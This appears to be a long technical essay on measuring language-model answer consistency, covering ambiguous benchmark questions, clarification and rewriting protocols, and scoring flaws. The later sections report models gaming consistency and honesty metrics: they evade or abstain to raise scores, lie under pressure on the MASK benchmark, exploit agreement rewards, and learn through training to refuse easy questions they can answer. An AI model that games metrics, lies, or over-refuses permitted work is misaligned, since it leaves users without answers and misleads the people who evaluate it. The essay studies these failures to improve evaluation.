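Models tend to have trouble with the same texts as people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared how 13 models and human annotators labelled the same texts. In the studies with more reliable human labels, the models' average agreement with one annotator was about 0.89 on texts that the other annotators found clear, and 0.66 on texts that divided them. Disagreement among models is therefore a good reason to inspect a question.

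A classifier model is cheaper than an annotator but makes more mistakes. The one Huang and colleagues used was right about three times in four. Su and Cardie found that models also differ from people in the kinds of ambiguity they report. Models too often reported that two people or things shared a name, and too rarely that the scope was unclear, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", where the answer could be a continent, a front or a battle. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages mainly made them label more questions as clear, and did not help them recognise ambiguous ones.

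Evaluators can also find ambiguous questions by comparing possible answers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering training questions by having a judge model compare the recorded answer with a common alternative. Beam's developers dropped a question as underspecified if both answers satisfied its constraints, and as contradictory if neither did. This method suits consistency tests well because an inconsistency already supplies two answers to compare. However, it depends on the judge's factual knowledge. A judge that lacks information about the 2016 film of *The Jungle Book* will reject Scarlett Johansson as the voice of the snake and miss the ambiguity.

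### Signals from the model's own answers

Many methods estimate a model's uncertainty from its probabilities or from the spread of its repeated answers. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) tested whether six such measures can distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones. They scored each measure by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen ambiguous question gets a higher value than a randomly chosen clear one, so guessing scores 0.5. For Llama-3.1-8B on AmbigQA, all six measures scored 0.54 or 0.55. Simple classifiers that used the model's internal activations scored 0.71 and 0.73, so the activations contain information about ambiguity that the six measures don't capture.

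The researchers then trained a separate ambiguity classifier and used its output to help predict which answers were wrong. For example, "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" can be correctly answered with 256 (all levels) or 21 (the levels before the difficulty stops rising). A predictor that relied on the spread of answers gave a 74% chance of error for this question. With the ambiguity classifier, the predicted chance fell to zero.

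The next table shows how well the spread of Qwen3-14B's answers ranked them for rejection, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is a random one.

| Dataset | Spread of answers alone | With the ambiguity labels | With the classifier's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| TriviaQA | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

Oddly, the classifier's predictions helped more than the labels it was trained to predict. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded probability is more useful than a yes-or-no label. The classifier may also have learned something about how difficult each question is. One of the six measures supports this. On TriviaQA, its score rose from 0.20 to 0.57 with the classifier's output but stayed at 0.20 with the labels. The AmbigQA labels came from people, so the rise from 0.42 to 0.47 is the cleanest estimate of how much knowing about ambiguity helps.

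Rewording a question and checking whether the answer changes can miss an ambiguity. As Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, a model has to interpret a question in order to paraphrase it, so its paraphrases tend to contain only the reading it chose. This can also affect consistency tests, since a model often writes their wordings. If the model took "the snake in *The Jungle Book*" to mean the one in the 1967 film, some wordings may mention a cartoon while the original does not.

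Chen and colleagues instead used fixed rules to make small changes to the questions. They replaced words with common synonyms, expanded "Who's" to "Who is", changed "Who" to "Which person", or put a phrase such as "Hey so" before the question. They measured the spread of all the answers together. On questions about pictures from one dataset, the AUROC was 0.75 to 0.79. On AmbigQA questions, it was 0.63 for one model but only 0.50 and 0.52 for the other two, which is little or no better than guessing.

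Evaluators can also look for unusual patterns in the answers of many models. A sound question should be easier for strong models than for weak ones. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) use statistics to flag questions that break this rule, such as those that models with high total scores tend to get wrong. Experts who inspected the flagged questions in nine benchmarks found clear flaws in up to 84% of them. But none of the statistics found all the flawed questions in GSM8K, and a valid question can also break the rule if it tests a different skill from the rest. The method also needs an answer key, which many consistency tests lack.

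### Clarification ensembling

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, separate ambiguity from ignorance by clarifying the question in several ways. Their method can be applied to questions such as "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?"

1. A model writes clarifications, such as "This means the 1967 film" and "This means the 2016 film".
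2. The evaluator adds each clarification to the question and samples several answers to each version.
3. The evaluator measures the spread of all the answers together, and the average spread within each version.
4. The difference between the two is the disagreement between versions.

Hou and colleagues measure spread by entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of each answer. With logarithms to base 2, an even split between two answers has an entropy of 1. The formula is

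total = disagreement between versions + average disagreement within versions

The table applies it to three models, with equal weight on the two films.

| Answers about the 1967 film | Answers about the 2016 film | Total | Between | Within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Holloway | Always Johansson | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half Holloway, half Johansson | Half Holloway, half Johansson | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always Holloway | Half Holloway, half Johansson | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.50 |

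The first two models could give identical answers to the original question, half Holloway and half Johansson. Clarifying the question shows that the first model has a stable answer for each film, the second has no stable answer for either, and the third has one only for the older film. The method can't show that any of the answers are right, since a model with a fixed wrong answer for each film would get the same values as the first.

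Hou and colleagues tested the method on GPT-3.5 Turbo with 200 AmbigQA questions. Disagreement between versions detected ambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.72 when GPT-4 wrote the clarifications, compared with 0.55 for the spread of answers to the original question. With the dataset's human clarifications, the AUROC was 0.90. This higher score shows how much detection depends on the quality of the clarifications, but it doesn't show how well the method works in practice, because an evaluator with a human list of readings already knows the question is ambiguous. A model writing the clarifications may miss a reading or invent one. Even on clear questions, GPT-4's clarifications produced some disagreement, averaging 0.28 compared with 0.67 on ambiguous ones.

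### Removing the question

Suppose that an evaluator has found the question about the snake, and that the model under test answered "Sterling Holloway" to one wording and "Scarlett Johansson" to another. There are at least five ways to deal with it, and the simplest is to remove it:

1. Two annotators who have not seen the model's replies list the readings of the question.
2. If both list the two films, the evaluator removes the question and all its rewordings, for every model in the comparison.
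3. The evaluator reports how many questions were removed, and the score with and without them.

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned samples from 15 benchmarks. They inspected by hand every question that at least one of several models got wrong, corrected wrong answer keys and removed badly written questions. They removed 352 of the 600 questions in a set about pictures. One question they removed from a reading test was "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?"

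Their procedure misses an ambiguous question if every model's interpretation happens to match the answer key. Similarly, an evaluator who inspects only contradictory answers in a consistency test will miss ambiguous questions that a model always interprets the same way.

Removing every question on which models disagree, without inspecting it, is a more serious mistake. Many of these questions are sound, and the disagreements on them are the failures the test is meant to find. After Vendrow and colleagues cleaned the benchmarks, on most of them no model got a perfect score, although the questions were easy. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first event more than 85% of the time.

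*MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for how many sound questions such a filter would delete. The researchers applied five rules to 8,831 questions about images, looking for signs of defects such as strong disagreement between models or a question that every model failed. The rules flagged 5,477 questions. Five judge models reviewed these, and human experts checked the ones that the judges called defective. This process confirmed defects in only 1,569 questions, or 29% of those flagged. The true number may be higher, because the experts did not check the questions that the judges had cleared. But even among 695 questions that all 12 models had failed, manual checks found defects in only 27.8%.

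Removing questions can change a consistency score substantially. Suppose a test has 10 ambiguous questions and 90 clear ones. The model gives conflicting answers to all 10 ambiguous questions and contradicts itself on 18 of the clear ones. Its raw score is 72%, and its score on the clear questions is 72/90, or 80%. If the evaluator removes the ambiguous questions and also half of the 18 real contradictions, because other models disagreed on those questions too, the score becomes 72/81, or 89%. Removing every question with conflicting answers would make it 100%.

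### Rewriting the question

Rewriting keeps the question in the test. The evaluator lists the readings, chooses one before looking at the model's replies, and adds the missing detail to every wording:

- "Who voiced the snake in Disney's 1967 film *The Jungle Book*?"
- "In Disney's 1967 film *The Jungle Book*, whose voice is the snake's?"

A second person checks that each wording now has only one reading and that the added detail doesn't reveal the answer. The evaluator then runs all the wordings again. Writing a second set of wordings about the 2016 film is even better, because a model that is consistent about one film may contradict itself about the other.

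Huang and colleagues ran the largest test of rewriting in the research covered here, to measure how far unclear questions lower accuracy scores. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each rewrote all the questions that the team's classifier had flagged in samples from four benchmarks. For each question, the rewriter received the original wording, the recorded answer and the classifier's reasons, with instructions to produce a question that the recorded answer would settle "without dispute". Each model then answered the questions that the other had rewritten. The table shows the F1 score, which measures how many words an answer shares with the recorded one.

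| Benchmark | GPT-4o before | GPT-4o after | Gemini before | Gemini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0% | 57.3% | 38.8% | 50.0% |
| HotpotQA | 34.6% | 51.8% | 41.2% | 50.6% |
| TriviaQA | 75.8% | 83.6% | 76.0% | 74.4% |
| FRAMES | 24.4% | 41.6% | 37.1% | 46.5% |

Scores rose in seven of the eight comparisons. When a judge model graded the answers by meaning, scores rose in all eight, with the largest gain on FRAMES, where GPT-4o went from 27.2% to 51.5%. The classifier also passed most of the rewritten questions as fully specified, but this is weaker evidence. The same classifier had chosen the questions, and some it had flagged by mistake would probably pass a second check even without a rewrite.

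Huang and colleagues call the result an upper bound because they held the recorded answer fixed. The rewriter knew the answer and could choose whichever reading made it correct, which someone asking a real question cannot do. If the recorded answer was wrong, the rewriter could invent a new question to fit it. The gain therefore combines the effect of a clearer question with the effect of choosing the reading that matches the recorded answer.

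Some of the published examples go well beyond clarification.

| Original question | Recorded answer | What the rewriter did |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the richest club in the championship? | Manchester City | Asked which club in the English Premier League had the highest revenue, so the competition may have changed |
| What colloquial umbrella do Rutgers and many Ivy League schools fall under? | Colonial colleges | Mentioned that the schools date from "the colonial period" |
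| What was the code name of the landing barge used to provide hot meals? | Operation Neptune | Asked for the code name of the naval assault on Normandy |
| Who was the King of Siam during the sixth deadliest single-day terrorist attack in US history? | King Prajadhipok | Named the attack and gave its date in 1927 |

The second rewrite leaks half the answer. The third changes what is being asked, apparently because the recorded answer is an operation, not a barge. The fourth removes the hardest step, identifying the attack. Huang and colleagues checked for leaks by measuring the word overlap between questions and their answers, which averaged about 0.1 or less. But the average can be low even if a few questions leak badly, and the question about Siam became easier without taking any new word from its answer.

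A consistency test can avoid most of these problems because it doesn't need a recorded answer. Whoever rewrites the question should see neither the recorded answer nor the model's replies. Evaluators can't use the gains in the table to predict how much rewriting will raise a consistency score, because accuracy can improve when the new question points to the recorded answer, whereas consistency depends on whether all the wordings lead to the same reading.

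### Starting from a complete question

When a question is already ambiguous, evaluators may not know what its author meant. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, avoid this by starting with complete questions and removing details. They study research agents, which search for documents and write long reports.

To learn what people leave out of their questions, one study collected conversations from three junior researchers who had reworded a question after an unsatisfactory reply. In 176 cases, the final version of the question contained information that was missing from the first. This information mostly concerned scope (such as time, place or population), technical terms, or preferences about the answer. GPT-5.4 mini then removed these kinds of detail from questions in three benchmarks, separately and together. Two of the researchers divided the results between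 them and checked that each variant had lost only the intended details. They revised 6% of the variants to make them sound more natural and 8% because a technical term was still too clear.

With all three kinds of detail missing, the agents' scores on one benchmark fell by 60% to 65%. An agent called Tongyi-DR, for example, fell from 0.84 to 0.33. The graders judged every report against the complete question, so a good report on a different reading lost marks. One question was about using tranexamic acid to treat bleeding after a tonsil operation. When the question didn't mention the operation, the agent wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The share of citations that supported the agents' claims did not change significantly, which suggests that the agents were answering a different question, not inventing more.

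Matched pairs like these help test a repair because the evaluator knows which detail is missing. If a method can't detect that "1967" is missing from the question about the snake, it is unlikely to detect subtler omissions.

### Asking the model for its reading

An evaluator can leave an ambiguous question unchanged and prompt the model to state its interpretation before answering. If one reply is "I take this to mean the 1967 film: Sterling Holloway" and another is "I take this to mean the 2016 film: Scarlett Johansson", the evaluator counts the pair as not comparable. If both replies specify the 1967 film but name different actors, the pair is a contradiction. The evaluator reports the share of comparable pairs along with the consistency score.

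The model should state how it reads the question before it answers. If the evaluator instead shows the model its two conflicting answers and asks what it meant, the model can easily invent a second reading to excuse the conflict. Su and Cardie found that models also tend to see ambiguity even in clear questions.

The evaluator can test a doubtful reading by asking about it directly. Suppose a model answers "HBO" to one wording of the *Homeland* question and gives the explanation that the question was about the first broadcast outside the United States. The evaluator then asks, in several new conversations, which network first broadcast *Homeland* outside the United States. If the model usually answers HBO, its explanation is at least coherent. If it names other networks, the stated reading doesn't explain the original answer, and the clash counts as a contradiction.

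A model that states its reading may still have chosen a poor one. In three of the four conditions that Wen and colleagues tested, agents that noticed a gap and stated an assumption lost more marks than agents that noticed nothing. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents mainly noticed the larger gaps, which were harder to fill by guessing.

### Letting the model ask

A model that asks "Do you mean the 1967 film or the 2016 one?" has handled the question well, but it has given no answer to compare. The evaluator can continue the conversation with a fixed reply:

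1. Before the test, the evaluator writes one reply to the question, such as "I mean the 1967 film."
2. If the model asks for clarification, a program sends that reply, in the same words every time.
3. The evaluator compares the final answers from conversations that received the reply.
4. If the model answers without asking, the evaluator records that it did so and does not compare its answer with the clarified ones unless it states the same reading.

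The fixed reply keeps a person or model from improvising, which might give more help in one conversation than in another. The evaluator should also test the model with the complete question from the start, because models may keep relying on an earlier interpretation after a late clarification.

The main limitation is that models seldom ask for clarification. Wen and colleagues found that, in one benchmark, GPT-5.4 did so on 18% of the questions that had lost all three kinds of detail, and Tongyi-DR on 1%. An instruction that permits clarifying questions may raise these rates, but it must be the same for every wording of a question.

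A model may also ask about the wrong thing. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, give the example of a problem that asks for x² + y without defining y, where a useful response points out that y is missing. They check a model's request against a reference statement of what is missing, and evaluators can do the same. If a model asks which language version of the film the user means, the fixed reply about 1967 still makes the final answers comparable, but the evaluator shouldn't credit the model with noticing the ambiguity. If the question lacks a fact, such as the value of y, the fixed reply must supply it.

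A judge model usually decides which responses count as clarifying questions. *AmbiSteer* (2026), a study of questions about images, had two people label 100 responses from each of its two datasets without seeing the judge's labels. On one dataset, they agreed on 97% of the responses. The sample from the other was chosen to include clear questions for which the model had needlessly listed several interpretations. Evaluators should include such cases too, because a model that asks for clarification on every question hasn't detected ambiguity.

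### Comparing sets of answers

The last protocol lets the model give an answer for each interpretation. *CondAmbigQA* (2025) provides a suitable format, in which the model lists each interpretation with the conditions it assumes and the answer that follows. The evaluator matches the interpretations across replies and compares the answers for each one.

| Reply | 1967 film | 2016 film |
|---|---|---|
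| First wording | Sterling Holloway | Scarlett Johansson |
| Second wording | Sterling Holloway | Not mentioned |
| Third wording | Scarlett Johansson | Scarlett Johansson |

The first two replies agree about the 1967 film. The second omits the 2016 film, which makes it incomplete but not contradictory. The third contradicts the other two about the 1967 film. A scorer that compared whole replies would record three disagreements without distinguishing the omission from the contradictions.

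It is best to report both the share of matched readings with the same answer and the share of all readings that appear in both replies. If evaluators report only the first, a model could avoid contradictions by describing its readings so narrowly that they never match, for example "the 1967 film in its original cinema release" in one reply and "the 1967 film on video" in the next. An annotator or judge has to decide whether such readings really differ. The protocol is also harder than ordinary question answering, because the model must produce the readings as well as answer the question under each one.

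### Blind annotation and control questions

All five protocols depend on someone's judgment about what a question means, and seeing the replies can bias that judgment. An annotator who has seen the conflicting replies "Holloway" and "Johansson" can easily find a second reading of the question. Annotators should therefore see the questions without the replies, and evaluators should mix questions that produced conflicting replies with questions that didn't.

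Using a model to flag questions can bias a later test of that model. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which presents a dataset for classifying speakers from what they say, chose many of the texts for relabelling because Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed with the original labels, and later tested the same model on the result. To limit the bias, it hid the model's output from the main annotators and included other models in the evaluation. It also warns readers about Claude's scores. Evaluators who use models to flag questions can avoid much of this bias by leaving out the model under test and by finalizing the list of removed or rewritten questions before testing it.

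Evaluators should also rewrite some clear questions in the same style, as controls. Adding a detail makes a question longer and may give the model a hint, so consistency could improve even if the original was clear. Suppose rewriting lowers the clash rate from 40% to 12% on ambiguous questions and from 15% to 10% on clear ones. The clear questions had no ambiguity to remove, so about 5 points of the 28-point improvement on ambiguous questions probably come from the rewriting itself, and about 23 from removing the ambiguity.

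### A procedure for one clashing pair

Suppose again that one wording of the question about the snake got "Sterling Holloway" and another got "Scarlett Johansson".

1. Repeat each wording several times with the same settings. If both answers appear under both wordings, the wording alone can't explain the clash, but the ambiguity still might.
2. Give both wordings, without the answers, to two annotators, and ask them to list the plausible readings. If they agree that the wordings share a single reading, keep the pair as a contradiction, unless step 1 shows that it is only chance variation. If each wording has a single reading but the two differ, the wordings are not equivalent, and the pair doesn't belong in the test.
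3. If the annotators find more than one reading, write a clear version of both wordings for each reading. Here that makes four questions, two about each film. Ask each one several times in new conversations.
4. Compare the answers within each reading. If the model names Holloway for one wording about the 1967 film and Johansson for the other, record a contradiction. If it answers one and abstains on the other, record a switch.
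5. If the answers within each reading agree, check that they account for the original pair. Holloway for 1967 and Johansson for 2016 do, so the contradiction was only apparent, and the evaluator replaces the original pair with the clear versions. If one of the original answers had been Idris Elba, who voiced the tiger in the 2016 film, neither reading would explain it, and the clash would stand.
6. If the annotators can't agree on the readings, mark the pair as unresolved and report the score twice, once with such pairs counted as contradictions and once without them.

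## Can a model raise its consistency score by abstaining?

Even when every question in a test is clear, a model can get a high consistency score by committing to very little. It can decline to answer, choose the neutral option, forecast 50% for every event or answer evasively, and common scoring methods reward each of these.

### Declining to answer

Suppose a test has 100 questions, each worded in two ways. A model that answers everything gives matching answers on 80 questions and contradictory answers on the other 20. The table shows how its score changes under three scoring rules if it starts to abstain.

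| Policy | Coverage | Drop pairs with an abstention | Abstention as one more answer | Count only contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Abstain on both wordings of the 20 unstable questions | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Abstain on one wording of each unstable question | 90% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Abstain on everything | 0% | Undefined | 100% | 100% |
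| Answer one easy question and abstain on the rest | 1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the scorer drops pairs that contain an abstention, a model can get a perfect score by giving matching answers to one pair and abstaining on the rest. A model that always abstains gets no score, because 0 ÷ 0 is undefined.

A model could use sampling to identify the questions on which its answers would clash, and abstain only on those. Suppose it privately answers each question five times and replies only if all five answers match. If each answer has a 60% chance of being Showtime and a 40% chance of being HBO, all five match with a probability of 0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵, or 8.8%. When the model does reply, it says Showtime 88% of the time, so its replies to two wordings agree 79% of the time when it answers both, up from 52% without abstention. It answers both wordings in fewer than 1% of pairs, and contradictions fall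 from 48% of all pairs to less than 0.2%, even though its private answers are still split 60/40 between Showtime and HBO.

### Always choosing the neutral option

In an opinion survey, "neutral" is a valid answer, so a model can avoid taking sides without abstaining. Kour and colleagues, whose survey places answers on a scale from −1 to 1 with neutral at 0, calculate two indices for each topic:

non-neutrality = average size of the model's positions, ignoring their sign

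topical consistency = 1 − standard deviation of the positions across the topic's questions

The second index starts from the average of the model's repeated answers to each question. Here are some possible answers to four questions on one topic.

| Positions | Non-neutrality | Topical consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

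Positions close to 0 are also close to one another, so a model that takes only weak stances must score well on consistency. No position is larger than 1, so the standard deviation can't exceed the square root of the non-neutrality index. If non-neutrality is 0.04, the standard deviation is at most 0.2 and topical consistency is at least 0.8. High consistency doesn't imply weak stances, however, since the model in the last row has strong opinions and is perfectly consistent.

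Across ten models and three ways of prompting them, the two indices had a correlation of about −0.9. Kour and colleagues see this as a tension between having strong opinions and being consistent. When asked for a direct answer, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.79 on non-neutrality and 0.36 on consistency, while the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.43 and 0.61. But some of the correlation comes from how the indices are calculated. The models in the second and third rows of the table change sides equally often, yet the one with milder opinions scores 0.5 on consistency and the other scores 0. The smaller Llama's higher consistency score is therefore weak evidence that its opinions are steadier.

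Individual models don't follow the pattern exactly. The GPT models refused most often when asked for a direct answer, and much less often when asked to reason first. With reasoning, GPT-4o's non-neutrality rose from 0.45 to 0.64 and its consistency fell from 0.54 to 0.49, as one would expect if refusals had been raising its consistency score. GPT-4 Turbo's non-neutrality also rose, from 0.43 to 0.57, but its consistency hardly changed.

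### Always answering 50%

A forecaster can do something similar by giving every event a probability of 50%. Paleka and colleagues test forecasters with ten checks. In the table below, F is the forecast, and P, Q and R are events.

| Check | Condition | If every forecast is 0.5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | Pass |
| Paraphrase | F(P) = F(Q) | 0.5 = 0.5 | Pass |
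| Consequence (P implies Q) | F(P) ≤ F(Q) | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 | Pass |
| And-or | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) | 1 = 1 | Pass |
| And | F(P and Q) is at least F(P) + F(Q) − 1 and at most the smaller of F(P) and F(Q) | 0 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 0.5 | Pass |
| Or | F(P or Q) is at least the larger of F(P) and F(Q) and at most their sum | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 1 | Pass |
| Expected evidence | F(P) = F(P given Q) × F(Q) + F(P given not Q) × (1 − F(Q)) | 0.5 = 0.25 + 0.25 | Pass |
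| But | F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q but not P) | 0.5 ≠ 1 | Fail |
| Conditional | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) | 0.25 ≠ 0.5 | Fail |
| Double conditional | F(P) × F(Q given P) × F(R given P and Q) = F(P and Q and R) | 0.125 ≠ 0.5 | Fail |

This forecaster gives the same answer to every question, but it fails only 30% of the checks. OpenAI's o1-mini failed an average of 46% of the checks on questions from forecasting websites and 48% on questions from news articles. The constant forecaster also does better on the arbitrage metric, which measures the size of the violations. Its three failures score about 0.17, 0.07 and 0.19, so its average over the ten checks is about 0.04, compared with 0.06 for o1-mini. Its Brier score is always 0.25, which is no better than guessing.

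Other constant forecasts also do well. A forecaster that answers 0 to everything meets every condition in the table except negation, because the other conditions reduce to statements such as 0 = 0 + 0 and 0 × 0 = 0.

Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster that always answers 50% would pass the paraphrase, expected evidence and negation checks, but they expect it to be hard to pass many different checks without a consistent model of the world. They also warn that a model trained for consistency could "Goodhart" it, a reference to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it. They found the correlation between consistency and accuracy in forecasters that had not been trained on the checks, and they left out any with a Brier score worse than 0.25.

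One study optimised GPT-4o-mini's forecasts for a few consistency checks by generating logically related questions and adjusting the forecasts to remove the arbitrage between them. The adjusted forecasts did better on those checks, but they did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy.

### The same flaw in a search for beliefs

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) had to deal with this problem directly, because they used consistency as a training target. Their method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a model's beliefs in its internal activations. For each yes-or-no question, they write one statement that answers "yes" and one that answers "no". A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the activations, gives each statement a probability of being true. Call these probabilities y and n. They should add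 up to 1, so the training penalises the probe by

consistency loss = (y + n − 1)²

A probe with all its weights set to zero gives every statement a probability of 0.5, and its consistency loss is 0. It has achieved this by ignoring the activations entirely. Burns and colleagues therefore add a second penalty:

confidence loss = (the smaller of y and n)²

| Probe's output | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
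|---|---|---|---|
| y = 0.5, n = 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| y = 0, n = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| y = 0.9, n = 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| y = 1, n = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The confidence loss would not work alone either, since a probe could reduce it to 0 by labeling both statements false. Together, the two losses push the probe to label one statement in each pair true and the other false.

The consistency and confidence terms don't ensure that the probe picks the true statement. A probe that called every "yes" statement true and every "no" statement false would have a total loss of 0 on any set of questions. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of the "yes" statements and of the "no" statements from each group before training, so that the probe can't easily tell the groups apart. The resulting probes were right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models'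 own answers after those were corrected for bias towards one answer. The confidence term would be a problem in other settings, because it would penalise a forecaster for saying that an event has a 50% chance, even if the forecaster believed it.

### Evasion in a test of honesty

A test can also treat a contradiction between two answers as evidence of lying. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares what a model says under pressure with what it says without that pressure.

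1. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, for example in a press statement for an employer.
2. The evaluator asks about the same fact neutrally, three times. If the fact is a matter of yes or no, two indirect questions follow.
3. A judge model works out which position each reply takes, if any. If the neutral answers disagree, the model has no consistent belief about the fact.
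4. The model has lied if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief.

The honesty score is 1 minus the share of examples on which the model lies. Ren and colleagues record evasive replies and missing beliefs separately, not as lies, so a model that evaded every pressure prompt would get a perfect score. A model that answered the neutral questions inconsistently would also get a perfect score on the examples that include them, because it would have no belief to contradict.

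Ren and colleagues have a good reason to separate evasion from lying. They use a standard definition of lying, which is stating something one believes to be false and intending the listener to accept it. Changing the subject does not meet that definition. Their benchmark deliberately covers only explicit falsehoods, not deception by withholding information. They also publish the shares of honest replies and lies, so readers can work out how often a model gave neither.

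| Model | Honest | Lies | Neither | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 55.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 86.9% |

In the full results, Llama 3.2 1B has the highest honesty score of any model but the lowest share of honest replies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B have almost the same score, although Claude gave honest replies more than twice as often.

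An evasive reply may also contain falsehoods. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives an example about a church with a rodent problem, where the tested fact was whether the staff knew about it. The model avoided that question but made up other details, including that the church was working with pest control. Under the MASK procedure, this reply did not count as deceptive. The paper considers such scoring errors less serious when the benchmark is used only to compare how prone models are to lying, which is its main purpose.

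Evasive answers matter more when researchers use the score to show that a technique makes a model honest. Ren and colleagues raised the score of Llama 2 models by 7 to 13 percentage points with two techniques, an instruction to be truthful and a change to the models' internal representations. The published gains don't show how much came from honesty and how much from evasion. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that its best method raised the share of "honest" answers from Llama 3.3 70B from 53.6% to 81.2%. Ren and colleagues found that this model did not lie in 55.1% of cases but was honest in only 24.7%. The starting figure of 53.6% is much closer to the first of these, so the gain may also include evasive answers.

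### Do models learn to exploit the score?

A metric can have a flaw that no model exploits. Llama 3.2 1B probably scores well on MASK because it is very small and has little factual knowledge. Its beliefs were correct on only 23% of the examples, and nothing suggests that anyone trained it to evade the questions. Evidence of exploitation has to come from training, where a model's behaviour changes in response to a reward.

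There is good evidence that models learn to exploit rewards for agreement. Some developers train models without an answer key by sampling a group of answers to each problem and rewarding those that match the majority. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) explains that this pushes a model towards whichever answer it already preferred, right or wrong. Sampling more randomly changes how fast this happens but doesn't prevent it. *From the Inside Out* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on competition mathematics. Agreement rose much faster than in training with correct answers, but accuracy did not rise with it. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that a model trained for a long time on rewards computed from its own outputs can learn to exploit the reward, and its performance can collapse.

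These results don't show that a reward for agreement makes models abstain, because a model that settles on its most common answer is still answering. If "I don't know" were already a model's most common reply to a question, the same reward would presumably make it more common still. *KnowRL* (2025) comes closer to showing this effect. It trained models to judge whether they could do tasks they had written themselves, and rewarded agreement between repeated judgments. The models began to write tasks that were too simple or too complex, on which agreement was easy. The researchers had to filter out tasks with words such as "image" and "video", because a text-only model will reliably say that it can't do them.

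In other experiments, models abstain far too much, but those experiments reward accuracy rather than consistency. A common scheme gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a model is right on 95% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones, in equal numbers, and the penalty is 4 points. It averages 0.95 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.75 points on an easy question and 0.2 − 4 × 0.8 = −3 on a hard one. The best policy is to answer only the easy questions, but abstaining on everything still scores higher (0) than answering everything (−1.125 per question).

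Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *Abstention as an Action* that training can lead to total abstention instead of the best policy. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard factual questions and tracked 500 easy ones that were not in the training set. Within ten training steps, the median probability that the model would answer these fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. When they repeated the training without the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones, which showed that losses on hard questions had taught it to decline easy ones too. The average reward rose towards 0 as the model stopped answering, so a developer who watched only the reward would have seen an improvement. A model with 7 billion parameters also stopped answering, but started again after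 more than 6,000 steps.

How often a model abstains depends heavily on the size of the penalty for a wrong answer. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, which it got right about 70% of the time when it answered. At that accuracy, answering and abstaining earn the same score if the penalty is 2.34 points. With a penalty four times as large, the model abstained on at least 99% of new problems, including all those it had solved in eight out of eight attempts before training. With a penalty only 25% above the break-even level, it still answered 94%, because its accuracy improved quickly enough for answering to earn more than abstaining. *TruthRL* (2025) found that rewarding abstention led to too much of it and penalising abstention led to more false answers, while giving it 0 points worked best.

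A consistency test that counted only contradictions would give the collapsed models a nearly perfect score, although nobody had rewarded them for consistency. There is little direct evidence that training for consistency or honesty increases evasion, and some evidence against it. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), models trained to be more honest gave coherent, relevant replies on MASK and did not change the subject. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that its trained models sometimes dodged harmful requests while appearing to comply, but models are supposed to withhold help with such requests, and the untrained model dodged them too.

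### When abstaining is the right response

A developer may want a model to abstain on unstable questions. If a model is asked which network first aired *Homeland* and answers Showtime 60% of the time and HBO 40% of the time, at most 60% of its answers can be right, since only one network aired it first. Instability therefore puts an upper limit on the model's accuracy on a question, which an evaluator can calculate without knowing the answer.

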